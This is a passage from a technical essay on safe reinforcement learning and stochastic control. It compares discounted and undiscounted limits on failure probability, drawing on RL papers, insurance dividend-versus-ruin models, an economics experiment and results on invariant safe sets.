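Only d = 0 would make the period unlimited, since any death would then break the cost limit. Lu and Yi's method can't certify a policy in that case, because it subtracts a small allowance for distant costs from the starting budget, and a budget of zero can't cover it. Their certificate is a table of the probability that the agent will exceed its cost limit, for each state, remaining cost budget and time. The algorithm fills in the table backwards from a last step, subtracting the discounted cost of each action from the budget and averaging over the possible next states. They choose the last step so that all later costs together can't exceed the allowance. After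 that step, every policy they consider follows the same behaviour, fixed in advance.

The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, so it samples each action in each state equally often. For every entry, it then uses the most pessimistic probabilities consistent with the samples. It uses the same samples for every policy, which matters because the number of policies can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

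Lu and Yi prove how much data this takes. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples is

$$\frac{M}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}+\frac{M}{\rho^2(1-\gamma)},$$

where M is the number of states multiplied by the number of actions, ε is the permitted loss of reward, and ρ is a safety margin. With high probability, the algorithm then returns a policy that satisfies the original constraint and earns nearly as much as the best policy that meets a slightly stricter version with margin ρ. They also prove that no learner can need substantially fewer samples in the worst case. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens the protected period about tenfold, but it multiplies the reward term by 1,000 and the safety term by 10.

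The theorem covers policies without randomness. It assumes a known bound on the number of possible next states and a planner that can solve the resulting optimisation problem, though solving it may be very slow. A second algorithm handles random policies, but it only approaches a point where small changes no longer help, and it may end without certifying any policy.

They tested the first algorithm on a simulated power network with a battery, where the cost was the overload on transmission lines and δ was 0.15. With 5,000 samples for each state and action, it found the best permitted policy in all 60 trials, with a return of 4.464. A comparison method that capped expected cost returned no policy with up to 10,000 samples, and even with perfect knowledge of the network its return would have been 4.455. The chance constraint excluded fewer useful policies, although the difference in return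 was only 0.2%. Overloads in this network don't end the run, so nothing in the experiment corresponds to death at step 231.

### A chance of continuing at every step

Milosevic and colleagues, whose agent must outlive a random clock, make survival part of the reward calculation too. Each action in each state has a continuation probability α. After the action, the model draws whether the run continues. If it doesn't, the agent gets no credit for that action or any later one. Averaging over these draws changes the usual equation for the value of an action to

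$$Q(s,a) = \alpha(s,a)\,r(s,a) + \gamma\,\alpha(s,a)\,E[Q(s',a')],$$

where r is the reward, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The continuation probability multiplies both the present reward and the discount on everything that follows. For an agent that works constantly with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.9999, the effective discount factor falls from 0.99 to 0.9899, and the value of working forever falls from 100 to 99.01.

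The constraint requires the agent to survive until the clock stops with probability at least ρ (here a survival level, not a margin). Let α be the agent's true chance of surviving each action. The discounted death probability is the chance that the agent dies before the clock stops, so

$$P(\text{the agent survives the clock}) = 1 - E[\gamma^{T-1}].$$

For constant work, this survival probability is 0.9901, which is 1 minus the 0.0099 calculated earlier. Requiring a survival probability of at least 0.9 is therefore the same as requiring a discounted death probability of at most 0.1, and it permits the same constant hazard forever. Milosevic and colleagues themselves give an example of a run that is safe for m steps and then certain to fail. Its survival probability is 1 − γ^m, which approaches 1 as m grows.

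In their experiments, α comes from the size of the agent's violations:

$$\alpha = e^{-\lambda\,(\text{total violation at this step})}.$$

With λ = 0.2, a violation of size 1 ends the run in the model with probability 0.18. The simulated body keeps moving, so this modelled termination is not a physical failure. The paper uses two algorithms, whose training objectives treat the steps after a modelled failure differently. VT-MPO leaves out later rewards but still counts the agent's later decisions, while AS-SAC leaves out both. Neither resets the simulator because of a violation.

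A limit on survival doesn't limit the amount of damage. If the agent can incur a cost only at the first step and λ = 0.2, a cost of 1 in 55% of runs and a cost of 1,000 in 10% of runs both give a survival probability of 0.9, but the average costs are 0.55 and 100. The paper proves that this gap can be arbitrarily large. The gap isn't a problem when the damage is death, since an agent can die only once. A second restriction does matter for death, because α depends only on the present state and action and so can't represent a remaining budget unless the designer adds one to the state.

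### Walking with a survival incentive

In the larger experiment, Milosevic and colleagues train three simulated humanoids, with 18, 22 and 90 muscles, and reward low muscular effort. Violations include walking slower than 1.085 or faster than 1.315 metres per second, striking the ground with more than 1.3 times body weight, and straining the joints. Each humanoid trained for 100 million steps, with three separate runs.

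They compare VT-MPO with Effort Weight Adaptation, an earlier method that adjusts the penalty on effort during training. The measure is how closely the gait matches human recordings, at each method's best checkpoint:

| Humanoid | VT-MPO | Effort Weight Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 18 muscles | 75.9% | 75.8% |
| 22 muscles | 70.1% | 69.3% |
| 90 muscles | 62.9% | 64.6% |

The results are close, and the paper calls the measure coarse. VT-MPO trained more smoothly and reached its best checkpoint on the largest humanoid after 21 million steps, compared with 90 million for the older method. The paper cautions against treating this gap as a difference in learning speed. The designers also searched extensively for the violation thresholds that gave the most human-like gait.

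The other experiment uses eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with a limit of 25 on the average cost of an episode. After a million steps, VT-MPO met the limit in six tasks and AS-SAC in five. Some of the results, as reward and then cost:

| Task | No safety limit (MPO) | VT-MPO | AS-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 8,654; 979 | 2,021; 1.6 | 2,608; 0.2 |
| Ant | 1,136; 254 | 829; 1.3 | 2,779; 0.4 |
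| PointPush | 6.3; 36.3 | 1.8; 13.4 | −0.3; 80.7 |
| CarButton | 26.0; 250 | 15.5; 303 | 0.1; 311 |

Both methods stayed far below the permitted cost in HalfCheetah and gave up most of the reward. In CarButton, both had costs more than ten times the limit. After longer training of three million steps, AS-SAC reduced its cost in CarButton to 4, but its reward was negative.

The choice of λ can strongly affect both safety and reward. In a separate test on HalfCheetah with a fixed λ, AS-SAC had an average cost of 975 at λ = 0.005 and 2.2 at λ = 0.05. At the lower value, it largely ignored violations and its reward was three times as high.

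None of these runs enforced a survival level ρ. The agents instead received a fixed survival bonus, 0 for the humanoids and 0.1 in Safety Gymnasium. Even with a bonus of 0, the humanoids had an incentive to survive, because their reward was 1 minus effort and stopped at a modelled death. The results therefore show how agents behave when they have an incentive to survive, but they don't show how well the method meets a chosen survival level. Milosevic and colleagues list that test as future work.

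### How long the tests last

None of these four papers trains an agent under a discounted limit and then counts its deaths over runs much longer than the discount's horizon. Shen and colleagues measure collisions over 3, 10 and 30 steps, although a safety discount of 0.995 corresponds to an average horizon of 200 steps. Lu and Yi measure how often the discounted cost exceeds its limit, but discounting gives little weight to late events.

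The humanoids come closest. Their clock runs for 100 steps on average, or 2.5 seconds, and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. In a test of the humanoid with 22 muscles, the modelled survival probability was 0.69 and the average episode lasted 922 steps. If the modelled hazard were the same at every step, modelled death would come after about 225 steps on average, and only about 2% of runs would reach step 922 without it. Violations needn't be spread so evenly, but the comparison shows that modelled death can come long before an episode ends. Milosevic and colleagues also trained this humanoid to maximise modelled survival alone. Its survival probability was 0.68, no better than before, and its violations were larger.

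A test of real survival would have to run much longer than the discount's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps for an agent with γ = 0.99. If that agent's tolerance is 0.1, the highest constant hazard the discounted limit permits is about 0.0011 per step. At that hazard, 10.5% of the agent's copies would die in runs of 100 steps, close to the tolerance. In runs of 1,000 steps 67% would die, and in runs of 10,000 steps fewer than one in 50,000 would survive.

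## A firm that pays dividends until ruin

The oldest case in which a discounted objective leads to certain death comes from insurance. An insurer needs a reserve to cover bad years, but its shareholders want dividends, which come out of that reserve. In 1957 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti asked which dividend policy has the highest discounted value. The best policy bankrupts the firm with probability 1, although the firm might survive forever if it paid no dividends.

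### De Finetti's model

*Optimal Dividend Payment in De Finetti Models* (Hipp, 2020) states the model in its simplest form. The firm's surplus is a whole number s. Each period, it rises by 1 with probability p > 1/2 or falls by 1 with probability q = 1−p. The firm may pay out any whole amount up to its surplus. If the surplus falls below 0, the firm is ruined and pays nothing more. The firm maximizes the expected sum of its dividends, with a dividend t periods away weighted by γ^t.

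De Finetti proved that the best policy uses a fixed barrier K: the firm keeps everything up to K and immediately pays out anything above it. To find K, define a function w by w(−1) = 0, w(0) = 1 and

$$w(s) = \gamma\,[\,p\,w(s+1) + q\,w(s-1)\,].$$

K is the surplus at which the increase w(s+1) − w(s) is smallest. For a firm that starts with surplus s at or below the barrier, the dividends are worth w(s)/(w(K+1) − w(K)).

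Take p = 0.6 and γ = 0.95. The values of w from surplus 0 to 4 are 1, 1.754, 2.411, 3.061 and 3.762. The smallest increase, about 0.649, is from surplus 2 to 3, so the barrier is 2. Starting from surplus 2, the dividends are worth 2.411/0.649 ≈ 3.71.

A comparison one unit above the barrier shows why the firm pays out. At surplus 3, it can pay 1 and continue from surplus 2, for a total value of 4.713. If it waits for one period instead, its surplus becomes 4 or 2, and the discounted average value is

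$$0.95 \times (0.6 \times 5.713 + 0.4 \times 3.713) \approx 4.667.$$

Keeping the third unit makes ruin less likely, but this is worth less to the shareholders than having the money a period earlier. At surplus 2, keeping the second unit is slightly better than paying it out, with a value of 3.713 rather than 3.702.

### Why ruin is certain

Since the firm never keeps more than 2, three losses in a row always ruin it. Three losses in a row have probability 0.4³ = 0.064, so a firm that is still alive has at least a 6.4% chance of ruin in the next three periods. Its probability of surviving 3n periods is therefore at most 0.936^n, which approaches 0 as n grows. The same argument works for any fixed barrier K, with K+1 losses in a row.

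From surplus 2, ruin comes after 20.6 periods on average. The discounted death probability is only about 0.480, because many of the ruins come late enough to lose much of their weight. A designer who capped it at 0.5 would accept this firm. If the firm never paid a dividend, its probability of eventual ruin would be

$$\psi_0(s) = (q/p)^{s+1},$$

which is 8/27 from surplus 2. It would therefore survive forever with probability 19/27, or about 0.70.

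The next table compares other barriers for a firm that starts with a surplus of 2. If the barrier is lower than 2, the firm pays out the difference at once.

| Barrier | Value of dividends | Average time to ruin | Discounted death probability | Eventual death probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.33 | 2.5 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.67 | 8.8 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.71 | 20.6 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.44 | 38.4 | 0.34 | 1 |
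| 4 | 3.02 | 65.2 | 0.26 | 1 |

Raising the barrier from 2 to 3 costs the shareholders about 7% and nearly doubles the firm's average life, but ruin remains certain.

Even with more patient shareholders, the firm pays dividends until ruin. With γ = 0.99 the best barrier is 8, and a firm starting there lasts 517 periods on average, or 129 years if a period is a quarter of a year. A firm with a surplus of 8 that paid no dividends would survive forever with probability 0.97.

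Dickson and Waters (2004), in *Some Optimal Dividends Problems*, find the same pattern in a model where premiums arrive continuously and claims come at random times. Their insurer starts with 20 times the average claim, earns 10% more in premiums than it expects to pay in claims, and discounts at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time. Of the barriers they list, 40 gives the highest expected value of dividends, 72.4, compared with 71.3 for a barrier of 50 and 47.0 for a barrier of 100. Ruin is certain under every barrier because the surplus can't grow past it. If the insurer paid no dividends, it would have an 85% chance of surviving forever, according to the standard ruin formula for this model.

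### Dutta and Radner's theorem

De Finetti's firm can't choose safer business when its reserve is low, and the result might depend on that limitation. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) studies a firm that has this choice. Its earnings fluctuate continuously, and at each moment the manager picks their average and variance from a set of options, which may depend on the firm's capital. The manager also decides how much to withdraw. The firm fails when its capital reaches zero, and profit means the expected discounted sum of withdrawals.

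Dutta and Radner prove that a manager who maximises this profit fails with probability 1, and that the expected time to failure is finite whatever the starting capital. The best withdrawal policy is again a barrier. A dollar kept in the firm earns something and insures against bankruptcy, but both benefits shrink as capital grows, and above the barrier they are worth less than paying the dollar to the owners. Each time capital is at the barrier, there is a positive probability that losses take it to zero before it returns. Dutta and Radner explain the finite expected life with a simplified version in which time moves in steps. The number of returns to the barrier before the firm fails then has a geometric distribution, so its average is finite.

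The manager takes more care when the firm is in danger. Near zero capital, the best choice is the option with the highest ratio of average earnings to variance, which is also what a manager who cared only about survival would pick. At the barrier, the manager does best with the option that has the highest average earnings, even if its variance is high. The caution near zero serves only to protect future withdrawals, and it disappears as the reserve recovers. An observer who saw only the firm's behaviour near bankruptcy might conclude that its manager valued survival for its own sake.

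The theorem requires that every option carry some risk and that at least one option with positive average earnings be available at every level of capital. Returns must also diminish, meaning that extra capital raises the highest available average earnings by less than the market interest on that capital. Dutta and Radner note that without diminishing returns, the maximum profit would be either infinite or zero. They also assume that the maximum profit is a sufficiently smooth function of capital, which they prove when the options don't depend on capital.

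Failure also has to be final. With costless refinancing the theorem wouldn't apply, because zero capital would no longer be a terminal state. Dutta and Radner's main model has no refinancing, but they discuss refinancing at a cost. The owners of a profit-maximising firm would then either scrap it the first time it ran out of money or refinance it every time. If the cost rises with each crisis, they may eventually prefer to scrap it. Dickson and Waters also study insurers that continue after ruin because someone injects new surplus.

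### Firms that can survive forever

A firm can have a positive probability of surviving forever if it withdraws less than it earns on average. Dutta and Radner give the formula for a firm with average earnings m, variance v and initial capital y that withdraws at a constant rate c below m:

$$P(T=\infty) = 1 - e^{-2(m-c)y/v}.$$

Suppose a firm starts with 50 and earns an average of 10 a year, with a variance of 100. If it withdraws 8 a year, its probability of surviving forever is 86%. At 9 a year the probability is 63%, and at 10 a year it is zero. Earnings that the firm doesn't withdraw add to its reserve, so the longer it lasts, the more losses it takes to ruin it.

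Dutta and Radner conclude that a firm can survive without maximising profit. Milton Friedman had defended the assumption that firms maximise profit by arguing that those that don't will lose their funding or go bankrupt. Suppose a firm could earn more than the return that investors demand. Its manager can copy the profit-maximising policy and pay investors their market return, but leave the manager's own share of the profit in the firm. This firm may still have money when the profit-maximising version would have failed. If it then withdraws money at a constant rate below its average earnings, it has a positive probability of surviving forever, at no loss to its investors.

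This requires some firms to be more productive than they need to be to earn the market return. If anyone could instantly copy the most productive firm without limit, competition would drive the surplus to zero and only profit maximisers would get funding. Otherwise, firms that never fail accumulate as new ones enter the market, while the average number of profit maximisers stays bounded, so the profit maximisers' share of all firms tends to zero. Takeovers could weaken this conclusion, since a firm with a large reserve is an attractive target, but Dutta and Radner leave that case open.

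### A cap on eventual ruin

A regulator who wants insurers to survive can limit the probability of ruin directly. Hipp gave a first solution to this problem in *Optimal Dividend Payment under a Ruin Constraint* (2003). The firm maximises the discounted value of its dividends subject to

$$P(T < \infty) \le \alpha,$$

where T is the time of ruin with dividends included. This is the undiscounted infinite-horizon constraint, with α in place of δ. For any α below 1 it excludes every policy that uses a fixed barrier forever.

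The cap can't always be met, because even a firm that pays nothing has a ruin probability of ψ₀(s). With p = 0.6 and a cap of 10%, a firm at surplus 4 has a ruin probability of (2/3)⁵ ≈ 13.2% without dividends, so no policy satisfies the cap. At surplus 5 the probability is (2/3)⁶ ≈ 8.8%, so dividends can add about 1.2 percentage points. A firm at surplus 4 can't meet the cap by waiting until it reaches 5, because it has a 4.8% chance of being ruined first, and that risk counts toward the cap.

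Fixed barriers fail because each dividend uses up some of the probability of survival. Suppose the firm has just paid a dividend and is back at barrier B. To pay the next one, it must climb to B+1 before it is ruined, and the probability of that is

$$\frac{1-\psi_0(B)}{1-\psi_0(B+1)}.$$

At B = 2 this is 0.877. The firm in the example pays about seven more units on average before it is ruined, and the chance that it pays at least n more is 0.877^n. At B = 10 the probability is 0.996, so the firm is far less likely to be ruined before it pays the next unit. A firm that never stops paying dividends has a positive chance of surviving forever only if its barrier keeps rising fast enough.

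The best strategies that Hipp found have this form. With p = 0.7, a discount factor of 1/1.03, a starting surplus of 4 and a cap of 20%, one strategy in the 2020 paper pays 13 single units from a barrier of 4. It then pays 19 from a barrier of 5 and 13 from a barrier of 6, and the barrier keeps rising after about every 11 to 13 payments. A firm without the cap would always keep its barrier at 4. The two firms pay the same way for the first 13 dividends, and the cap only delays later ones, which discounting has already made less valuable.

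### The running allowance

Hipp (2018), in *Company Value with Ruin Constraint in a Discrete Model*, calls the firm's remaining risk budget the running allowed ruin probability. Suppose it is α now and the firm pays no dividend in this period. The firm then assigns an allowance β₁ to the case in which its surplus rises and β₂ to the case in which it falls, such that

$$p\,\beta_1 + q\,\beta_2 = \alpha.$$

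Each allowance must be at least the probability of ruin if the firm starts from the new surplus and pays no dividends, or the firm couldn't stay within it. The average allowance stays constant over time, so the allowance is a martingale. This average counts a ruined firm's allowance as 1. At surplus 0, a loss ruins the firm, so β₂ = 1 and β₁ = (α−q)/(1−q), which matches the budget rule for the agent that works or shelters.

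For the firm with p = 0.6, a surplus of 5 and a cap of 10%, the split that Hipp uses between dividends changes the allowance to 7.1% after a gain and 14.3% after a loss. The average, weighted by probability, is still 10% (0.6 × 7.1% + 0.4 × 14.3%). The allowance falls after a gain because a richer firm is less likely to fail. Both allowances are slightly above the unavoidable ruin probabilities of 5.9% and 13.2%.

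Paying a dividend lowers the surplus but not the allowance, so the firm can pay only if the allowance covers the unavoidable risk at the lower surplus. With this split, our firm cannot pay even one unit until its surplus reaches 8, where its allowance is 3.905% and the unavoidable risk after the payment is 3.902%. Under de Finetti's policy with γ = 0.95, the firm would have paid out 3 units immediately.

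If the board reset its 10% cap on the probability of ruin every period, like the re-planning controllers described earlier, it could pay 1 whenever the surplus reached 6, because the probability of ruin would then be 8.8% if the firm paid no more dividends. The firm would have a fixed barrier of 5 and be certain to fail, after about 126 periods on average.

The allowance makes the problem much harder to compute. The best action depends only on the surplus when there is no cap, but under a cap, two firms with the same surplus may have different allowances and need different actions. The planner must also choose how to split the allowance in every period. Since the allowance can take any value between 0 and 1, Hipp (2018) used a grid of 100,000 values and 800 rounds of calculation. Hipp attributes the complexity partly to combining a discounted objective with an undiscounted constraint. Shortcuts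 based on the split above are much faster, but Hipp (2020) leaves open whether they find the best strategy.

### What the cap costs

In the 2018 example, with p = 0.7 and a surplus of 4, the cap of 20% reduces the value of dividends from 13.10 to 12.82, or by about 2%. Hipp concludes that a ruin constraint is "rather cheap". (The same paper reported a higher value of 12.91, but Hipp withdrew it in 2020 because the strategy behind it exceeded the cap.)

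This firm had plenty of room, however. Without dividends its ruin probability is only 1.4%, far below the cap. Hipp's 2020 results for a surplus of 1 show what happens when there is little room. The ruin probability without dividends is then 18.4%. In the table, the values without a cap come from de Finetti's formula, and the others belong to the best strategies Hipp found:

| Interest rate per period | No cap | Cap of 20% | Cap of 18.5% |
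|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13.93 | 12.72 (9% less) | 11.10 (20% less) |
| 3% | 9.23 | 7.80 (16% less) | 6.38 (31% less) |
| 5% | 5.68 | 4.06 (28% less) | 2.94 (48% less) |
| 7% | 4.33 | 2.59 (40% less) | 1.67 (61% less) |

The cost rises with the interest rate because the cap delays dividends, and impatient shareholders lose more from a delay. It also rises as the cap approaches the unavoidable risk. The strategies may not be optimal, so the true losses could be somewhat smaller, but a ruin cap is clearly costly for a poor firm with impatient owners.

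### Penalties for ruin

Instead of capping the probability of ruin, one can subtract a penalty L from the objective when ruin happens. If the penalty loses value over time at the same rate as the dividends, an ordinary recursion works again:

$$V(s) = \max\{\,1 + V(s-1),\; \gamma\,[\,p\,V(s+1) + q\,V(s-1)\,]\,\}, \qquad V(-1) = -L.$$

The firm can choose the first option, paying out one unit, only when it has a unit to pay. The value depends only on the surplus, so the firm no longer needs a running allowance.

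For p = 0.6 and γ = 0.95, a ruin penalty of 15 raises the best barrier from 2 to 5. From surplus 5, the firm then lasts about 126 periods on average, and its discounted death probability is 0.099. It satisfies a 10% cap on discounted death probability even though it is certain to fail. Under an undiscounted cap of 10%, the same firm would have to reach a higher surplus before paying its first dividend, and then keep raising its barrier. A larger penalty raises the barrier further, but it stays finite for any finite penalty. When ruin is 200 periods away, a penalty of 15 has a present value of only 0.0005.

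Several papers impose a discounted limit on ruin directly. Hernández, Junca and Moreno-Franco (2016), in *A time of ruin constrained optimal dividend problem for spectrally one-sided Lévy*, require E[e^(−qT)] to stay below a chosen level, where T is the time of ruin and q is the discount rate for dividends, not a loss probability. Their model allows the surplus to jump in one direction. They choose this form of limit because it fits easily into the model, and they solve the problem by searching over penalties. *Optimal dividend payments under a time of ruin constraint* (2014) had already shown that, for an insurer whose claims follow an exponential distribution, the best penalised value equals the best value under the limit.

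*Optimality of refraction strategies for a constrained dividend problem* (Junca, Moreno-Franco and colleagues, 2018) adds a maximum rate at which the firm can pay dividends. The best policy is then to pay at the maximum rate when the surplus is above a threshold and pay nothing when it is below. If the maximum rate is lower than average earnings, the surplus can keep growing even while the firm pays, so the firm may survive forever. This chance of survival comes from the limit on dividends, since the discounted limit on ruin would have allowed certain ruin.

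Hipp (2018) also tried a penalty for ruin that isn't discounted. At 3% interest, a dividend 100 periods away is worth only 5% of its face value, while the penalty for ruin at that time still counts in full. The best barrier therefore rises as time passes, even if the surplus is the same. In the example with surplus 4, a penalty of 2.94 gave a ruin probability of 19.98% and dividends worth 12.845, slightly more than the strategies with a running allowance. A penalty of 2.93 gave a ruin probability of 20.15%. No penalty gives exactly 20%, and the Mars landing example has the same kind of gap.

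### People who hold too much cash

All these models assume that the manager calculates correctly and wants only dividends. In *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, Oprea (2014) tested how people behave in a similar situation. Each participant controlled a cash account whose balance rose or fell by a fixed amount five times a second, with rises slightly more likely. Before each round, the participant set a barrier. The computer moved any cash above it into the participant's earnings. If the balance fell below zero, the account was bankrupt for the rest of the round.

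The experiment created discounting by giving each round a small, constant probability of ending after every move. When a round ended, any cash still in the account was lost. According to the instructions in Oprea's supplement, participants earned 5 cents for each point beyond 30 that they withdrew in a round, and they kept their withdrawals even if the account went bankrupt. They played dozens of rounds, so they had many chances to learn.

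Oprea used two sets of parameters. Under one, the policy with the highest expected earnings also had a high survival rate, and participants moved decisively towards it. Under the other, the most profitable policy often led to bankruptcy, and participants kept setting their barriers too high, which improved their chance of survival but reduced their expected earnings. The profit-maximising barrier was 7 in both cases, so a change in the best policy doesn't explain the difference in behaviour.

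Risk aversion doesn't explain the hoarding. Cash in the account is at risk from losses and from the end of the round, while withdrawn cash is safe, so a risk-averse participant should withdraw more. Oprea calculated that an extremely risk-averse participant would set the barrier at zero, which guarantees bankruptcy but makes earnings certain. The median participant could have raised expected earnings and made them less variable by lowering the barrier to the optimum.

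Oprea concludes that many participants had a bias towards survival. Changes to the feedback, the parameters and the framing didn't remove it. The experiment is a demanding test because its clock was real, so no bankruptcy could come after the end of a round. Participants therefore had no financial reason to value survival beyond its effect on their withdrawals.

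## A system that must stay safe for unlimited time

An insurer can meet a cap on the probability of eventual ruin because its reserve can grow, making ruin less and less likely. Cordiano and colleagues impose the same kind of limit on a vehicle, even though it has no such reserve. The probability that the vehicle leaves a safe set at any point over unlimited time may not exceed a tolerance. They discount the running cost but not this probability. Whether any controller can meet such a limit depends on how the hazard behaves in the long run.

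### Counting only the first violation

The controller adds three variables to the physical state x:

$$\xi_{t+1} = \xi_t\,\mathbf{1}\{x_{t+1}\text{ is safe}\}, \qquad \psi_{t+1} = \xi_t-\xi_{t+1}, \qquad \phi_{t+1} = \gamma\phi_t.$$

The first, ξ, is the memory variable described at the start, which drops permanently from 1 to 0 at the first violation. The second, ψ, equals 1 at the step of the first violation and 0 at every other step. The third, φ, starts at 1 and holds the current discount, γ^t. Because ψ equals 1 at most once in a run, its expected total is the probability that the system ever leaves the safe set. If leaving is fatal, capping that total gives the undiscounted infinite-horizon constraint.

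To find a policy, the method puts a price λ on the first violation and minimises

$$E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}(\phi_t\,\ell_t + \lambda\,\psi_t)\Big],$$

where ℓ is the running cost. Like Hipp's undiscounted penalty for ruin, the price gains importance relative to the running cost as time passes. The method adjusts λ after each round of planning, as the Mars landing planner does, in steps that shrink over time. The right λ depends on the starting state. Where no policy can meet the limit, λ grows without bound, which tells the designer that the limit is unattainable from there.

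Cordiano and colleagues claim that this procedure ends with a deterministic policy that is optimal and feasible. Their proof assumes that the risk of successive policies converges, which it may not. Suppose one action is safe and costs 1, another costs nothing and fails with probability 0.2, and the tolerance is 0.1. The risky action has the lower penalised cost when λ is below 5, and the safe action does when λ is above 5. The updates push λ towards 5, and the policy keeps switching between the two actions. The best policy chooses between them by tossing a fair coin and costs 0.5 on average, which no deterministic policy can match within the tolerance. Hipp's insurer had the same difficulty, because no undiscounted penalty gave a ruin probability of exactly 20%. The problem doesn't arise where risk changes smoothly with λ, as it may with continuous controls and noise.

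The test case is a simulated vehicle that moves 0.8 units per step and chooses only its heading, while random disturbances push it by up to 0.3 units in each direction. It must get round a long rectangular obstacle to a target on the other side, with a collision probability of at most 0.1. Neural networks approximate the cost of continuing from each position, one for the time before a collision and one for the time after. The comparison is with a re-planning controller that looks six steps ahead and avoids the obstacle under 25 sampled sequences of disturbances:

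| | Learned controller | Re-planning controller |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a collision | 4.5% | 17% |
| Average discounted cost | 528.3 | 672.0 |
| Average computing time per step | 0.01 s | 2.94 s |

These figures come from 200 runs from one starting point. According to the paper, the re-planning controller needed more samples to meet the limit, and its solver often hit a ten-second cut-off near the obstacle. After a collision, the learned controller continues through the obstacle by the lowest-cost route, which a vehicle destroyed by the collision could not do. The paper attributes the learned controller's lower cost to this behaviour. Collisions were so few that the re-planning controller's short window and time limit probably contribute to the difference as well.

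The learned controller kept collisions within the 10% limit from 168 of 185 starting points, with 500 runs from each. The rate was between 10% and 20% at 11 points and higher at the other six, reaching 71% at worst. Cordiano and colleagues mention approximation errors and limited training data as possible causes. Their guarantee covers the exact method, not the networks.

The main test lasted only 30 steps, although the limit covers unlimited time. The short test is reasonable here because the obstacle is 3 units from the target, and a vehicle that always steers for the target can stay within about 1.2 units of it under every possible disturbance. Once the vehicle has passed the obstacle and settled near the target, its hazard can be exactly zero.

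### How fast the hazards must fall

A hazard that never reaches zero can also be compatible with permanent survival, if it falls fast enough. Suppose the hazards h₁, h₂, … are all below 1 and depend only on time. The probability of surviving forever is then

$$P(T=\infty) = \prod_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-h_t), \qquad\text{which is positive exactly when}\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} h_t < \infty.$$

The proof starts from the fact that 1−h is never more than e^(−h), so the chance of surviving n steps is at most e^(−(h₁+…+hₙ)), which goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the hazards after some step m add up to less than 1/2, and by Boole's inequality an agent alive at that point has at least an even chance of surviving forever. It reaches that point with positive probability because every hazard is below 1. If luck also affects the hazard, as it does for a firm, the rule applies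 to the average hazard among survivors.

If the hazards have a finite sum, the agent has some chance of surviving forever, but a tolerance δ requires that chance to be at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.1, hazards that add up to at most 0.1 always meet the limit, and hazards that add up to more than −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.1054 always break it. The work-or-shelter agent was allowed 1,053 working steps, whose hazards add up to 0.1053, between these two bounds.

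Suppose two agents both start with a hazard of 0.0608. The first has a hazard of 0.0608/t² at step t. These hazards add up to about 0.1, and the exact probability of eventual death is 0.097, so the agent meets the limit. The second has a hazard of 0.0608/t. This also falls towards zero, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, so the agent is certain to die eventually. Half of its copies are dead after about 48,000 steps, and a tenth are still alive after 10^16 steps. Its average lifetime is infinite even though it dies with probability 1, so a long average lifetime is not evidence that an agent can meet a permanent limit.

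If every action carries a hazard of at least some fixed u > 0, the system eventually fails with probability 1. No policy can then satisfy the limit for any tolerance below 1, however small u is.

### Regions the system never leaves

In most systems the hazard depends on where the system is, and the designer doesn't know in advance how it will change over time. *Characterization and Computation of Infinite-Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes* (Tkachev and Abate, 2012) gives a condition for this case. A set of states is absorbing if a system inside it stays there with probability 1. The terminal state is absorbing, but the sets of interest here lie inside the safe set, like the area around the vehicle's target.

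The theorem applies when the safe set is compact, which in ordinary space means bounded and including its boundary, and when small changes in the state only slightly change the odds of the next state. Under these conditions, the probability of staying safe forever is zero from every starting state exactly when the safe set contains no absorbing subset. Without such a subset, there is a number of steps m and a probability ρ below 1 such that the chance of surviving m steps is at most ρ from any starting state. The chance of surviving km steps is then at most ρ^k.

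De Finetti's firm with its barrier at 2 fits this description. It has three living states and can be ruined from any of them, so m is 3 and ρ is 0.936, the values used earlier to show that its ruin is certain. If the firm pays no dividends, its surplus has no upper bound, so the safe set is no longer compact and the theorem doesn't apply. The firm then has a 70% chance of surviving forever, even though every state carries some risk of ruin.

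Tkachev and Abate also explain why small modelling errors matter over unlimited time. If a system can stay safe forever, adding a fixed probability of leaving the safe set at each step, however small, reduces its best chance of staying safe forever from 1 to 0. An engineer who knows only that the hazard is below one in a billion per step can therefore conclude that the risk over the next thousand steps is below one in a million, but not whether the system meets a limit on risk over unlimited time. To meet such a limit, the system needs a hazard that is exactly zero somewhere or falls fast enough.

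The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) listed computing the absorbing sets for systems with continuous states as an open problem. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, make progress for systems whose disturbances come from a known bounded set. They prove that some starting state has a positive chance of permanent safety exactly when the safe set contains a robust invariant set, a region the system can't leave under any disturbance in the known set.

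The proof considers the states with the highest chance of staying safe forever. That chance is the average of the chances at the possible next states, none of which can be higher. An average can equal the maximum only if practically all the values do, so the system keeps moving among these best states. The highest chance is therefore 1. This means that whether permanent safety is possible from at least one state depends on which disturbances can occur, not on their probabilities.

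Those probabilities do affect the chance of reaching the safe region. Wu and colleagues search for a region with the invariance property and use sampled disturbances to bound the probability that the system reaches it safely within K steps. If each step goes as required with probability at least 0.99 and K is 10, the system stays safe forever with probability at least 0.99^10 ≈ 0.90. By their formula, about 4,900 samples give 99% confidence in this bound when the search adjusts 20 coefficients. The practical version covers systems described by polynomials. A failed search doesn't prove that no such region exists.

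### Disturbances that are unbounded but fade

Many control engineers assume bounded disturbances when they want a permanent guarantee. Cordiano and colleagues show that this isn't strictly necessary. Suppose a policy brings the system towards a target at the origin in the sense that

$$E\|x_t\|^2 \le c\,\rho^t\,\|x_0\|^2, \qquad \rho<1.$$

Suppose also that the system is safe whenever ‖x‖² is below a. The probability of a violation at step t is then at most E‖x_t‖²/a, by the same reasoning as in Chebyshev's inequality. These bounds shrink geometrically, so their sum is finite:

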